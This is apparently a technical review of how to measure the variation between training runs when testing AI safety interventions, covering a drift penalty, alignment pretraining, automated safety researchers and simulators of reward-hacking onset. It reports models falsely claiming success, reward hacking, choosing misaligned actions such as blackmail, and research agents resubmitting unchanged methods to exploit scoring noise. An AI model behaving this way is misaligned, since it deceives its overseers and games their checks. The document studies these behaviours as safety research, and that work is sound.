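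Testing an intervention on models from several developers covers more variation, but those models may also have much in common. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from three companies had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. These results concern errors on individual questions, so they don't show that an intervention would affect all these models similarly, but they make it risky to assume that the models' weaknesses are unrelated.

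The intraclass correlation may also change with scale. Chang and colleagues found that the pretraining run had roughly the same influence at three model sizes, but the models all came from one family and the largest had a billion weights. Kwok and colleagues found that longer pretraining sometimes made fine-tuning less stable, so the correlation may differ in a model trained on far more text. An estimate from small models can help in planning an experiment on a larger one, but that experiment needs at least two base models to show whether the estimate still holds.

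## What have tests of interventions across several runs found?

Feng and colleagues tested whether an intervention makes trained models more alike, using 20 matched pairs of small models and 19 pairs of larger ones. Three other intervention studies from 2026 relied mainly on one trained model per condition. Some of their effects are large enough to be convincing even so, but none of the three studies measured how the worst runs behave.

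### A penalty for drifting from the starting model

To keep the habit of admitting failure from drifting during training, Feng and colleagues added a penalty that grows as the model moves away from the fine-tuned model it started from. Let $\pi$ be the probability that the current model gives to a token it has just written, and $\pi_0$ the probability that the starting model gives to the same token. The penalty for that token is

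$$\beta\left(\frac{\pi_0}{\pi} - 1 - \ln\frac{\pi_0}{\pi}\right).$$

This is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. It applies to every token of a wrong answer in the required format, but not to correct answers. The formula has no term for admissions, so a developer can use it without first defining or detecting the behaviour to be preserved. Feng and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.04 before seeing any results.

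They matched each penalised run with an unpenalised run that had the same seed. The table gives the standard deviation of the admission rate with the penalty as a percentage of its value without:

| Experiment | Pairs | Remaining standard deviation | Change in solve rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 20 | 47% (24% to 80%) | −6.0 (−8.9 to −3.1) |
| Qwen 1.5B, shortest path | 20 | 30% (18% to 47%) | −8.3 (−12.6 to −4.0) |
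| Qwen 7B, Countdown, first set | 11 | 26% (4% to 70%) | +6.2 (−2.1 to +14.5) |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown, second set | 8 | 36% (17% to 73%) | +8.0 (−2.0 to +17.9) |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown, both sets | 19 | 32% (21% to 43%) | +6.9 (+1.2 to +12.6) |

The intervals are at the 97.5% level, except those for shortest paths, which are at 95%. The standard deviation fell from 0.189 to 0.089 in the small Countdown models and from 0.28 to 0.09 in the large ones. The mean admission rate hardly changed in the small models but more than doubled in the large ones.

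The second set of 7B pairs is the strongest part of this evidence. After analysing the first 11 pairs, Feng and colleagues listed the eight remaining eligible seeds and repeated the experiment on them with the same settings. The reduction was somewhat smaller the second time, but the difference is well within what chance could produce. The first 11 pairs were not conclusive, because leaving out any one of four particular pairs meant the interval included the possibility of no reduction. With all 19 pairs, the interval excluded that possibility whichever single pair was left out.

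The small models became more consistent with the penalty but solved fewer problems. The admission rate counts only failed answers, and the penalised models failed more often, which partly offsets the benefit. For example, if the penalty lowered the solve rate from 42% to 36% and raised the admission rate from 0.626 to 0.684, the share of all answers that were wrong and unacknowledged would fall only from about 22% to 20%. The large models solved more problems with the penalty, but Feng and colleagues caution that this result comes from a single model and task.

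### Slower learning as an explanation

Admission rates vary more between runs as training goes on, so an intervention that only slowed learning would also reduce this variation. Feng and colleagues therefore compared the penalised small models at the end of training with the unpenalised ones at step 150 of 300, which by then had solved about as many problems. The standard deviation across runs was 0.089 with the penalty, 36% lower than the 0.139 without it.

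On a logarithmic scale, slower learning accounts for about two fifths of the total reduction. The evidence for the rest of the reduction is weaker than the evidence for the total. If we treat the two sets of runs as independent samples from normal distributions, the difference between 0.139 and 0.089 is about 1.9 standard errors, just short of significance at the 5% level. Feng and colleagues also chose this comparison after seeing the results. Slower learning is unlikely to explain the reduction in the 7B models, because the penalised runs solved more problems.

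Feng and colleagues also tested whether the penalty makes training less sensitive to chance. They took ten models trained with the penalty for 150 steps and continued each one eight times, four with the penalty and four without. The typical standard deviation of the admission rate within each group of four was 0.065 with the penalty and 0.138 without, and the penalty reduced the spread for eight of the ten models. The solve rate was about four points lower with the penalty. When they introduced the penalty halfway through training that had begun without it, the spread fell by 40%, but the interval around that estimate included no change. It is therefore unclear whether adding the penalty late gives the same benefit.

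It may be hard for the penalty to reduce the spread without also reducing the number of problems solved. Applying it only to the reasoning in failed answers reduced both about as much as the full version did. Applying it only to the few tokens around the point where an admission would begin had no detectable effect on either. However, the interval for that narrower version extended to a reduction of about 40% in the standard deviation, so it may have some benefit that 20 pairs were too few to detect.

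### Testing the change in spread

The test for comparing two standard deviations can be worked through with the 1.5B Countdown figures. The ratio is $0.189/0.089 \approx 2.1$, and its logarithm is 0.75. For 20 runs per arm and a bell curve, the standard error of the logarithm is $1/\sqrt{19} \approx 0.23$, so

$$z = \frac{0.75}{0.23} \approx 3.3.$$

If the penalty had no effect on the spread, a result this extreme would occur about once in a thousand experiments. This calculation ignores the pairing, which is cautious, because a correlation of $r$ between partners multiplies the variance of the logarithm by $1 - r^2$, so any correlation would make the result more significant. The calculation also assumes a bell curve, which is less cautious. Feng and colleagues calculated their published interval by resampling pairs, and it implies a standard error of about 0.27 and a $z$ of about 2.8.

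Twenty runs per arm were enough because the penalty roughly halved the standard deviation, and detecting a halving takes 18 runs per arm. Detecting a drop to a third, as in the 7B models, takes about eight runs per arm, which is the size of the second 7B set.

### What happened to the worst runs

A narrower spread brings in both ends of the distribution. Feng and colleagues classified how failed answers ended, using a separate method for each model size. In the small models, the lowest admission rate in any run rose from 37% to 49%, while the highest fell from 91% to 83%. The table separates the two kinds of failed answer that contain no admission:

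| Share of failed answers | Mean without penalty | Worst run without penalty | Mean with penalty | Worst run with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, silent wrong answer | 14% | 51% | 10% | 32% |
| 1.5B, false claim of success | 18% | 28% | 18% | 28% |
| 7B, silent wrong answer | 21% | 46% | 2% | 6% |
| 7B, false claim of success | 27% | 59% | 14% | 28% |

In the small models, the penalty did not reduce false claims of success, which are arguably the more harmful kind because they actively mislead the reader. The worst run made them as often as before. A developer who looked only at the standard deviation of the admission rate would miss this.

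Among the large models, the worst runs were better with the penalty on both measures. The lowest admission rate with the penalty was 71%. Without it, rates averaged 52% and ranged from 4% to 94%, so at least six of the 19 runs must have been below 71%. If the penalty had no effect, the six lowest of the 38 runs would all be unpenalised only about 1% of the time. This is direct evidence that the penalty made low admission rates rarer, but such rates were common without it, occurring in about a third of runs or more.

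The experiments provide very little information about outcomes that affect one run in a hundred. Suppose that 1% of penalised runs of the small model stop admitting failure entirely. An experiment with 20 runs would have an 82% chance of including none of them, and its results would then look like the published ones. If one such run had appeared, the standard deviation with the penalty would have been about 0.18, almost the same as without it. The measured reduction in spread therefore describes most runs and depends on the sample containing no extreme run.

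The penalty also keeps each run close to the single fine-tuned model that all runs in an experiment started from, so it preserves that model's existing behavior. If repeating the fine-tuning sometimes produced a starting model that rarely admitted failure, the penalty would tend to keep such admissions rare in the runs that started from it.

### Studies with one trained model per condition

Repeating a run is much more expensive when the intervention changes pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models behave better if their pretraining text contains stories and articles about AI systems that behave well. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tested the same documents on a more capable model, adding them in a separate stage after pretraining. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*,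 Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents invent and test safety training methods for small models.

| Study | Trained models per condition | What the reported uncertainty covers |
|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues | one | eight ways of formatting each question |
| OpenAI | one | differences between three particular models |
| Chen and colleagues | one per method from the agents, three per human idea | test questions, audit conversations or repeated searches |

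None of the three studies reports the share of bad runs or any other tail statistic across training runs. Such statistics can't be calculated from one model per condition.

A single run per arm can still give good evidence about an average if the effect is large enough. The difference between two single runs has a standard error of $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs, so the effect must be about four times $\sigma$ for 80% power. An experiment with one run per arm cannot estimate $\sigma$, so the reader has to take a value from another experiment and judge whether it applies.

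### Pretraining on documents about AI

Tice and colleagues pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on about 500 billion tokens each. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. For two more, they added about 1% synthetic documents to the ordinary text. These documents showed AI systems facing high-stakes choices and behaving well in one model's data and badly in the other's. The researchers said they could not repeat the runs with other seeds because each took about 20,000 hours on H100 processors.

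The test had 4,174 scenarios in which the model, prompted to act as an AI assistant, chose between an aligned action and a misaligned one. The team based 2,671 of the scenarios on articles and similar sources, and the synthetic documents covered situations from these. The other 1,503 came from a textbook and had no matching documents.

| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, article scenarios | Misaligned choices, textbook scenarios |
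|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The error bars in the main figure are standard errors over eight question formats (four wordings, each with two answer orders). They show how much one model's score varies with the question format and don't include variation between pretraining runs.

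If pretraining runs varied here with the standard deviation of 2.7 points that Chang and colleagues estimated, the difference between two single runs would have a standard error of 3.8 points. The fall from 45% to 9% with documents about aligned AI would be more than nine standard errors, and the effect of removing AI discussion would be nearly four. The rise from 45% to 51% with documents about misaligned AI would be only 1.6, so the evidence that these documents make a model worse is much weaker than the evidence that documents about aligned AI make it better. The textbook scenarios also showed no harm from documents about misaligned AI.

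The borrowed value might be too small. If the standard deviation were 18.5 points, as it was for the Countdown admission rate, even a 36-point fall would be only about 1.4 standard errors. Tice and colleagues cite research suggesting that the training dynamics of language models are stable across seeds, and they report results at several checkpoints. But the Countdown runs showed that training can be stable across seeds in one respect and not in another. Checkpoints from a single run also share the same seed, so they can't show how much results vary across seeds.

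The main result is unlikely to be due to chance, for two reasons. First, the synthetic documents covered the tested behaviour directly and consistently, and in Feng and colleagues' experiments, behaviour that training had tied to a clear cue varied little. Second, Tice and colleagues also trained versions that received the documents only in the last tenth or the last hundredth of training, and their misalignment rates before post-training also fell sharply. These versions branched off from the same pretraining run as the ordinary model, so luck in pretraining could not have caused the difference.

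The smaller differences are less certain. After the same post-training, the model that had seen the good examples throughout pretraining chose the misaligned action 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for the model that had seen them only at the very end. A two-point gap between single runs is no basis for deciding when to add the documents. The paper also reports a loss of 2 to 4 points in average capability, with the caveat that it was not possible to measure how much of that would arise from the seed alone.

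The experiment provides no information about rare failures, however large the average effect. Suppose the documents reduce misaligned choices to 9% in 99 runs out of 100 and leave them at 45% in the remaining one. A single run would give the published result 99% of the time.

### Adding the documents to a more capable model

OpenAI started from a pretrained model similar in size to its reasoning model o4-mini. It trained one copy on 230,000 of the documents about aligned AI, a second on the same number about misaligned AI, and a third on neither. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and question answering, with no safety training.

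On the scenarios from Tice and colleagues, the three models scored in the expected order, though the differences were smaller than in the original study. Three runs would fall in a predicted order by chance one time in six, so this result is modest support by itself, but it agrees with the earlier one. The model trained on good examples and the model trained on bad examples scored similarly on five of seven sets of more realistic chat tests. On the other two, the model trained on good examples did better on blackmail, and the model trained on bad examples did better on concern for people's long-term well-being. The three models' average scores did not differ significantly on tests where they acted as agents.

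The model trained on good examples and the model trained on bad examples received the same amount of extra training, so any difference between them comes from the content of the documents or from chance. Because the model without documents had no extra training, its lower scores on some chat tests could have causes other than the documents' content.

With single runs, however, the lack of a difference is weak evidence. The three models shared their pretraining, so random differences between them could come only from later training. If that randomness had a standard deviation of 2.1 points, as Chang and colleagues estimated for post-training seeds, the comparison would have 80% power only for differences of about eight points or more. The true standard deviation may be much larger, because the reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers and not safe behaviour, as in the Countdown experiments.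 A standard deviation of 18.5 points would raise the detectable difference to about 73 points.

OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and concludes that the documents did not meaningfully improve its model's alignment. That fairly describes the models it trained, but it would take repeated runs to establish that the documents have little effect on this kind of recipe. It would also take repeated runs to confirm the surprising cases in which bad examples seemed to help.

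### Methods found by automated researchers

Chen and colleagues, by contrast, tested a great many methods using very little compute per run. They had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception and sycophancy, in open models with 2 to 7 billion weights. Each method trained one model for about 30 minutes on one processor. A method's score was the percentage by which it closed the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect one, combined over three to five benchmarks. The best methods' scores ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking.

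Each of these is the highest of many noisy scores, about 150 in a typical search. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest score would be about 13 points above the true value. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias in their comparison with 30 ideas from human researchers, each trained with three seeds. In 26 cases, the agents tried to exploit the noise by resubmitting an unchanged method. One of these repeats reached the top three for its kind of failure by luck, but it was never a reported method.

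Other results do not depend on the inflated scores. The leading method for each of the ten kinds of failure also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. If the methods were useless, all ten would do this about once in a thousand times. The selected methods also worked when Chen and colleagues used them in new training runs on larger models. This is good evidence that the search usually finds a method that helps on average, because the relevant observations for that claim are the ten kinds of failure, and the effect was consistent across them.

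It is less clear that the top method is better than an ordinary one. In simulated conversations designed to provoke deception, where lower scores are safer, the untrained model scored 7.5, a mid-ranked method 5.4 and the top method 5.7. For prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing, the corresponding scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. Either selection on noise or a real limit on further improvement would produce this pattern.

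The same study shows that individually inconclusive results can together reveal a consistent effect. Its check on general skills rejected a method if the 95% interval for any skill lay entirely below the untrained model's interval. With 200 to 300 test questions per skill, the check could catch only drops larger than roughly 11 to 13 points. All ten winning methods passed, yet all ten lowered the score for following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Several of the ten used the same untrained model as their baseline, so the results are not fully independent, but a real decline is much more likely than ten drops by chance.

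For questions about the search itself, the unit of replication is a whole search. Chen and colleagues ran 30 searches that started from a human idea and 30 that did not, and their intervals correctly describe variation between searches. They found no advantage from the human ideas. They also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered, but ran only one search per condition. The conditions differed by six to nine points, but repeated searches under the same condition differed by more, so they treat the results as suggestive.

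Chen and colleagues list estimating very rare risks as future work, which would let agents train against them. Until then, choosing methods by their best single run could make very bad runs more likely, because it tends to select methods whose results vary a lot. Suppose 150 methods have the same true average score, but half have a standard deviation of 2 points between runs and the other half 6. The winner will almost certainly come from the more variable half. A developer who retrains with it should expect the same average score as with any other method, but a greater risk of a very bad run than with most methods in the steadier half.

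## How can a small budget of training runs be spent well?

A training run takes far more compute than a test prompt. For *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024), Madaan, Singh and colleagues pretrained ten language models with 7 billion weights each, changing only the seed. Each run used 256 A100 processors for about 60 hours, or roughly 15,000 A100-hours. Testing a finished model on 13 benchmarks, with about 60,000 questions in total, took 28 A100-hours. At that rate, one more run uses as much compute as about 33 million more test questions. By the earlier formula, detecting a fall in the share of bad runs from 10% to 1% takes 97 runs per arm, or about 3 million A100-hours across both arms.

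Several methods can get more information from a small number of training runs, but most add an assumption, and most work better for averages than for rare failures.

### Dividing a budget between runs and prompts

Let a run cost $c_r$ and a test prompt $c_p$. With $n$ runs and $m$ fresh prompts for each, the budget is $C = n(c_r + mc_p)$, and the mean failure rate has variance $(\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2/m)/n$. Substituting for $n$ gives

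$$\frac{1}{C}\left(\sigma_b^2 + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{m}\right)(c_r + mc_p).$$

More prompts shrink the first bracket and enlarge the second. After multiplying out, only $\sigma_b^2c_pm$ and $\sigma_w^2c_r/m$ depend on $m$, and their sum is smallest when they are equal:

$$m = \sqrt{\frac{c_r}{c_p}\cdot\frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_b^2}}.$$

The budget $C$ has dropped out, so extra money should buy more runs and not more prompts per run.

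For example, a reinforcement learning run of a 4-billion-weight model took about 49 A100-hours on average in the experiments of Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*. If a prompt takes 1.7 seconds on one A100, as in the tests by Madaan and colleagues, a run costs as much as 104,000 prompts. In the earlier example with a mean failure rate of 2% and a between-run standard deviation of 1.96 points, $\sigma_w^2/\sigma_b^2$ is 50. The best $m$ is then about 2,300. With about 1,000 A100-hours to spend, the choices compare as follows:

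| Prompts per run | Runs | Standard error of the mean failure rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 0.54 |
| 2,300 | 20 | 0.44 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 0.62 |
| 1,000,000 | 2 | 1.39 |

At the optimum, testing takes only 2% of the budget, but rarer failures justify more testing. If runs fail on one prompt in 10,000 on average, with a dispersion of 0.5, the best $m$ is about 46,000 and testing takes 30% of the budget.

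Testing each model on fewer prompts can greatly increase the number of training runs needed. Madaan and colleagues tried a published method that estimates a benchmark score from 100 selected questions. For a benchmark of about 10,000 questions, this would save less than five A100-hours per model, but it raised the standard deviation between seeds from 0.21 to 2.06 points. Matching the precision of the full benchmark would take almost 100 times as many runs.

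The formula for $m$ applies when estimating the mean. To count bad runs, an investigator needs only enough prompts to classify each run as good or bad. If good runs fail on 2% of prompts and bad runs on 20%, 100 prompts per run are enough to keep the misclassification rate below 1% for both kinds. The rest of the budget can go to training.

### Stopping when the answer is clear

An investigator could train a few runs at a time and stop once the difference is significant. But repeating an ordinary 5% test after each of five equal batches gives a false alarm about 14% of the time. *AdaStop* (Mathieu, Della Vecchia and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by dividing the 5% among the planned tests, so each of five tests can add at most one percentage point to the false-alarm rate. After each batch, it runs a permutation test on the difference in means, using all the runs so far.

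On published results for the robot-control algorithms SAC and TD3, with batches of four and a limit of 20 runs per algorithm, the method had 82% power and used 12 runs per algorithm on average. Tests with a fixed sample size needed 15 for 80% power. The method saves few runs when there is no difference to find. In the paper's own robot experiments, the comparisons that found no difference were the ones that used the full 30 runs. Stopping early also exaggerates the effect, because the experiment stops when the measured difference happens to be large.

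This method is almost no help in detecting rare bad runs. In one simulation, Mathieu and colleagues gave two arms the same mean, but 10% of the runs in one arm formed a separate cluster ten standard deviations away. With up to 25 runs per arm, the test reported a difference at most about 20% of the time. They count each such report as an error because the means were equal, and they consider the error rate acceptable for such a difficult case. But an investigator looking for bad runs would want the test to report the difference, and it usually did not. Counting bad runs doesn't allow early stopping either, because with five runs per arm, the first test can reach the 1% level only if all five runs in one arm are bad and none in the other are.

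A developer can reject a bad recipe with fewer runs by stopping at the first bad run. Suppose the developer plans 59 runs and will accept the recipe only if all are clean, which would show with 95% confidence that at most 5% of runs are bad. One bad run is enough to reject the recipe, so stopping there doesn't change the error rate. If 20% of runs are bad, this takes five runs on average, but a recipe that passes always takes all 59.

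### Adjusting for luck with training logs

Training software records many statistics as a run proceeds, and some of them predict the final result. Huang (2026), in *Can Training Logs Make Model Comparisons More Precise?*, used them to remove part of the seed noise. If $Y_i$ is the final score of run $i$ and $X_i$ a statistic from its log, the adjusted score is

$$Y_i - \theta(X_i - \bar X).$$

With the best value of $\theta$, this adjustment reduces the variance by a fraction $\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between $X$ and $Y$. Estimating $\theta$ from $n$ runs adds back a fraction of roughly $1/n$, so the adjustment helps only if $\rho^2$ exceeds $1/n$. Huang estimates $\theta$ separately for each arm. If an intervention changes the log statistic itself, a joint adjustment could remove part of the intervention's effect.

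Huang trained 450 image classifiers, 50 for each combination of three architectures and three data sets. The statistic, chosen in advance, was the loss on held-out images a third of the way through training. With 50 runs per architecture, using it narrowed the confidence interval for the difference between two architectures in eight of nine comparisons, by 1.9% to 8.8%. The largest improvement is equivalent to adding about ten runs per architecture. With only ten runs per architecture, using the statistic widened all nine intervals.

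Choosing the statistic that correlated best with the result in the available runs increased the variance in six of the nine combinations, by up to 41%. The logs contained between 672 and 1,719 candidate statistics. Every combination had useful ones, but 50 runs were too few to identify them reliably.

The logs may be less useful for predicting unsafe behaviour. Admission rates halfway through the Countdown runs had a rank correlation of 0.14 with the final rates. If the ordinary correlation is similar, $\rho^2$ is about 0.02, and adjustment would need about 50 runs per arm before it made the estimate more precise. Adjustment also improves only the estimate of the mean. It can't be used to count the bad runs, because the adjusted scores are not the failure rates of real models.

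### Branching from checkpoints

Several runs can share the expensive early part of training and separate later. If the shared part costs $c_s$, each branch costs $c_b$, and the branches have intraclass correlation $\rho$, the argument used for prompts gives the best number of branches per checkpoint:

$$k = \sqrt{\frac{c_s}{c_b}\cdot\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}.$$

If pretraining takes 15,000 A100-hours, later training takes 49, and $\rho = 0.63$ (the value implied by the variance shares of Chang and colleagues), then $k$ is about 14. Using 14 branches per pretraining run instead of one cuts the variance of the mean by 35% and takes 4% more compute. Adding more branches could not cut the variance by more than 37%, because the rest comes from pretraining.

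Branching from a shared run can also make a finding look more general than it is. Chang and colleagues compared 91 templates for adversarial prompts. The same template worked best on both models in 67% of pairs that shared a pretraining run, but in only 27% of pairs with different pretraining seeds. Using branches to study bad runs also assumes that the damage happens after the branch point.

### Smaller models as stand-ins

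Each run takes less compute with a small model. In Deng and colleagues' experiments, a run with a 0.6-billion-weight model took about 13 A100-hours, roughly a quarter of the time needed with a 4-billion-weight model. The investigator then has to assume that the small model fails as often as the large one and responds to the intervention in the same way.

The share of failed runs can change with model size even when successful runs behave predictably. Zhao and colleagues found an artificial task on which average accuracy falls over some ranges of model size because fewer runs succeed, although the average among successful runs keeps rising. The effect of an intervention can also depend on size. The drift penalty of Feng and colleagues made their 1.5-billion-weight models solve fewer problems and left false claims of success unchanged, but their 7-billion-weight models solved more problems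 and made fewer false claims.

A small model may also be unable to do the test. After 210 billion tokens of training, the models of Madaan and colleagues scored 26% on MMLU, a four-choice exam where guessing gives 25%. When scored on the probabilities of the full answer texts instead of the letters A to D, the same models got 37%, and the standard deviation between seeds fell from 0.57 to 0.22 points. A small model used in place of a large one may therefore need a different measure.

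### Measuring a precursor

If a rare failure always develops from something more common, an investigator can count that precursor instead. Suppose half of all runs show the precursor, a fifth of those become bad, and an intervention halves the precursor's rate. The share of bad runs then falls from 10% to 5%. Detecting that fall directly takes 432 runs per arm, while detecting the precursor's fall from 50% to 25% takes 55. This approach assumes that the intervention affects bad runs only through the precursor.

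Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, measured such a precursor for *reward hacking*, where a model earns reward by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. They trained models to write programs that had to pass incomplete tests. At each checkpoint, they asked the model to assess a fixed set of programs that passed those tests but did not solve the problem. The precursor score was the share of these programs for which the model showed that it clearly understood the gap between the tests and the task.

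Averaged over runs, the precursor score passed 0.35 about 40 steps before hacking reached a sustained rate of 25%. The score also helped predict later hacking better than the current hacking rate alone. Among checkpoints with less than 5% hacking, those with low precursor scores averaged 5% hacking 20 steps later, while those with high scores averaged 37%.

But the precursor stopped tracking the failure when the reward changed. Beigi and colleagues copied a checkpoint with 40% hacking and continued training it with complete tests. Hacking fell to 3%, while the precursor stayed near 0.73, so an investigator who measured only the precursor would have concluded that correcting the reward did nothing. The precursor was still a useful warning, because when the flawed tests returned after 80 steps, hacking rose back to 25% within 22 steps, compared with 164 steps in the original training. A precursor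 can therefore help investigators decide which runs to watch, but a claim about the failure rate requires measuring the failure itself in some runs.

### Simulating runs with SimHack

Deng and colleagues combined several of these ideas to try to predict when hacking would take over in a planned reinforcement learning run, using only cheaper runs of other recipes. They define the *onset* as the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers are hacks. Repeated runs of one recipe have different onsets, so the prediction is a distribution of onsets across runs rather than a single step.

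Their data set contains 325 runs of 33 recipes on programming problems, with more than 19 million answers, and took about 9,000 A100-hours. The simulator, SimHack, ignores the model's weights. For each training prompt, it keeps the probabilities that an answer is correct, a hack or something else. At each simulated step it draws answers $B_t$ from these probabilities $S_t$ and updates them:

$$S_{t+1} \propto \alpha(B_t)\odot S_t + \beta(B_t).$$

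The factor $\alpha$ strengthens or weakens existing tendencies, and $\beta$ adds new ones. Both depend on the whole batch, so rewarding a hack on one prompt can make hacks more likely on others. The simulator learns $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from real runs.

In the main test, Deng and colleagues fitted SimHack to ten runs of one recipe with the 0.6-billion-weight model. They then simulated 100 runs for each of eight recipes with the 4-billion-weight model, which differed in learning rate, order of prompts or number of answers per prompt. Each of these recipes had ten real runs. They repeatedly split the ten in half and asked whether the simulator or the first five runs better predicted the other five:

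| | SimHack | Five real runs of the target recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the median onset | 11.3% | 23.5% |
| Rank correlation between predicted and actual medians | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Loss for the 20th percentile of onset | 0.079 | 0.083 |

Part of each error comes from the five held-out runs, whose median is imprecise. If the test had used averages instead of medians, forecasting with the average of all ten runs would still have given an error of about 11.8%, half that of the five-run forecast. SimHack's error is therefore about as small as this test could show.

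The ten small runs took about 133 A100-hours, while five real runs of all eight recipes would take about 1,960. The 133 hours exclude measuring the starting model, for which the data set has 1,024 answers to each of 992 problems, about 20 times as many answers as a typical training run of a 4-billion-weight model generates. The method therefore saves the most compute when many planned recipes share a starting model. SimHack also requires the new recipe to use the same pool of prompts and needs a reliable way to recognise hacks.

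Deng and colleagues used SimHack to choose the order of a model's training problems. They designed several orders by hand, kept the four that looked best in simulation, and tested them in real runs against four standard orders. On average, onset came 96.6% later with the selected orders, and the models wrote slightly more correct programs before it. Because the runs were new, luck in the simulation could not have produced this result. But the comparison doesn't show how much of the delay came from the simulator rather than the hand design, since they didn't test the rejected orders in real runs.

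### Runs that never fail

Some runs reach the end of training without an onset. Their onset is a *censored* observation: the investigator knows only that it would come after the last step, if at all. Survival analysis, which medical researchers developed for patients still alive when a study ends, uses this partial information. The Kaplan–Meier estimate of the share of runs still without an onset at step $t$ is

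$$\hat S(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right),$$

where $d_i$ runs have their onset at step $t_i$, and $n_i$ runs were still in training without one just before it. Suppose an experiment plans ten runs of 300 steps:

| Step | What happens | Runs still at risk | Estimated share without onset afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | onset | 10 | 90% |
| 120 | onset | 9 | 80% |
| 150 | onset | 8 | 70% |
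| 180 | a run crashes | 7 | 70% |
| 210 | onset | 6 | 58% |
| 300 | training ends | 5 | 58% |

The crashed run counts as evidence until step 180 and then drops out. Averaging only the four observed onsets would give a mean onset of step 140, far too early for a recipe in which most runs never hack. The estimate assumes that censoring is unrelated to the risk of hacking, so it would be wrong if a developer had stopped a run because it seemed about to hack.

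Deng and colleagues instead record the last step as the onset of a clean run. This biases the mean but doesn't change any percentile that falls before the last step. It can also make prediction look easier than it is. For the recipe with the lowest learning rate, both forecasts had zero error, probably because most runs never reached an onset. Without that recipe, the average error is 12.9% for the SimHack forecast and 26.9% for the forecast from five real runs.

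A *Cox model* relates onset to other variables by assuming that each variable multiplies the hazard, which is the chance of an onset at each step for a run that has not had one. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) fitted one to 33 runs of 300 steps. Their variable was exposure, the number of rewarded hacks of a given kind they expected per step, based on tests before training. Each one-unit increase in log exposure multiplied the hazard by 10.5, with an interval from 5.1 to 58.8. The interval is wide partly because only 12 runs had an onset, and those started from just three checkpoints.

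The precision of a survival analysis depends mainly on the number of onsets. Detecting a halving of the hazard with 80% power takes about 65 onsets across two equal arms. If 90% of untreated runs hack before training ends, that requires about 41 runs per arm, compared with 51 when the investigator only counts which runs hacked. If only 10% hack, it requires about 430 runs per arm, which is close to the number needed for counting, so recording when failures occur barely reduces the number of runs needed when failures are rare.

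### The worst 1% of runs

SimHack's advantage shrinks towards the tail. In estimating the median, it beat five real runs on six of eight recipes, lost on one and tied on one. For the 20th percentile, which describes the runs that start hacking early, it won on four, lost on three and tied on one. Deng and colleagues did not test lower percentiles, and ten runs per recipe are too few to test them on a single recipe.

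A simulator can generate 10,000 runs with little compute, enough to estimate the first percentile of onset directly. But if 1% of real runs fail in a way that the others don't, ten reference runs have a 90% chance of including none of them, which would leave the simulator no examples of that failure to learn from. Pooling the target runs across recipes would allow a rough check. If the first-percentile forecasts were right, about one of the 80 real target runs should have an onset earlier than its forecast. Three or more would suggest that the forecasts were too optimistic.

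Branching, or continuing a partly trained run several times, could produce more bad runs if bad runs show an early sign. Parulekar and Liu split rare events on prompts into stages, and the same method could work for training. Suppose one run in ten shows a sign halfway through, and one in ten of those becomes bad. An investigator trains 50 runs to the halfway point, finds about five with the sign, and continues each of them 20 times. About ten of the 100 continuations would be bad. This takes as much compute as 75 full runs, which would have a 47% chance of including no bad runs. The estimate would still be rough because all the continuations come from about five runs, and it would miss any bad runs that develop without the sign.

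Otherwise, the investigator has to train enough runs to see the bad ones. Detecting a fall in their share from 1% to 0.1% takes about 1,057 runs per arm. At the compute per run given above, that is 32 million A100-hours for pretraining a 7-billion-weight model and about 104,000 for reinforcement learning on a 4-billion-weight model. Reinforcement learning on a 0.6-billion-weight model would take about 28,000, less than two of the pretraining runs. A large developer could afford an experiment of that size, but the result would apply to larger models only if bad runs arise in the same way at both sizes.
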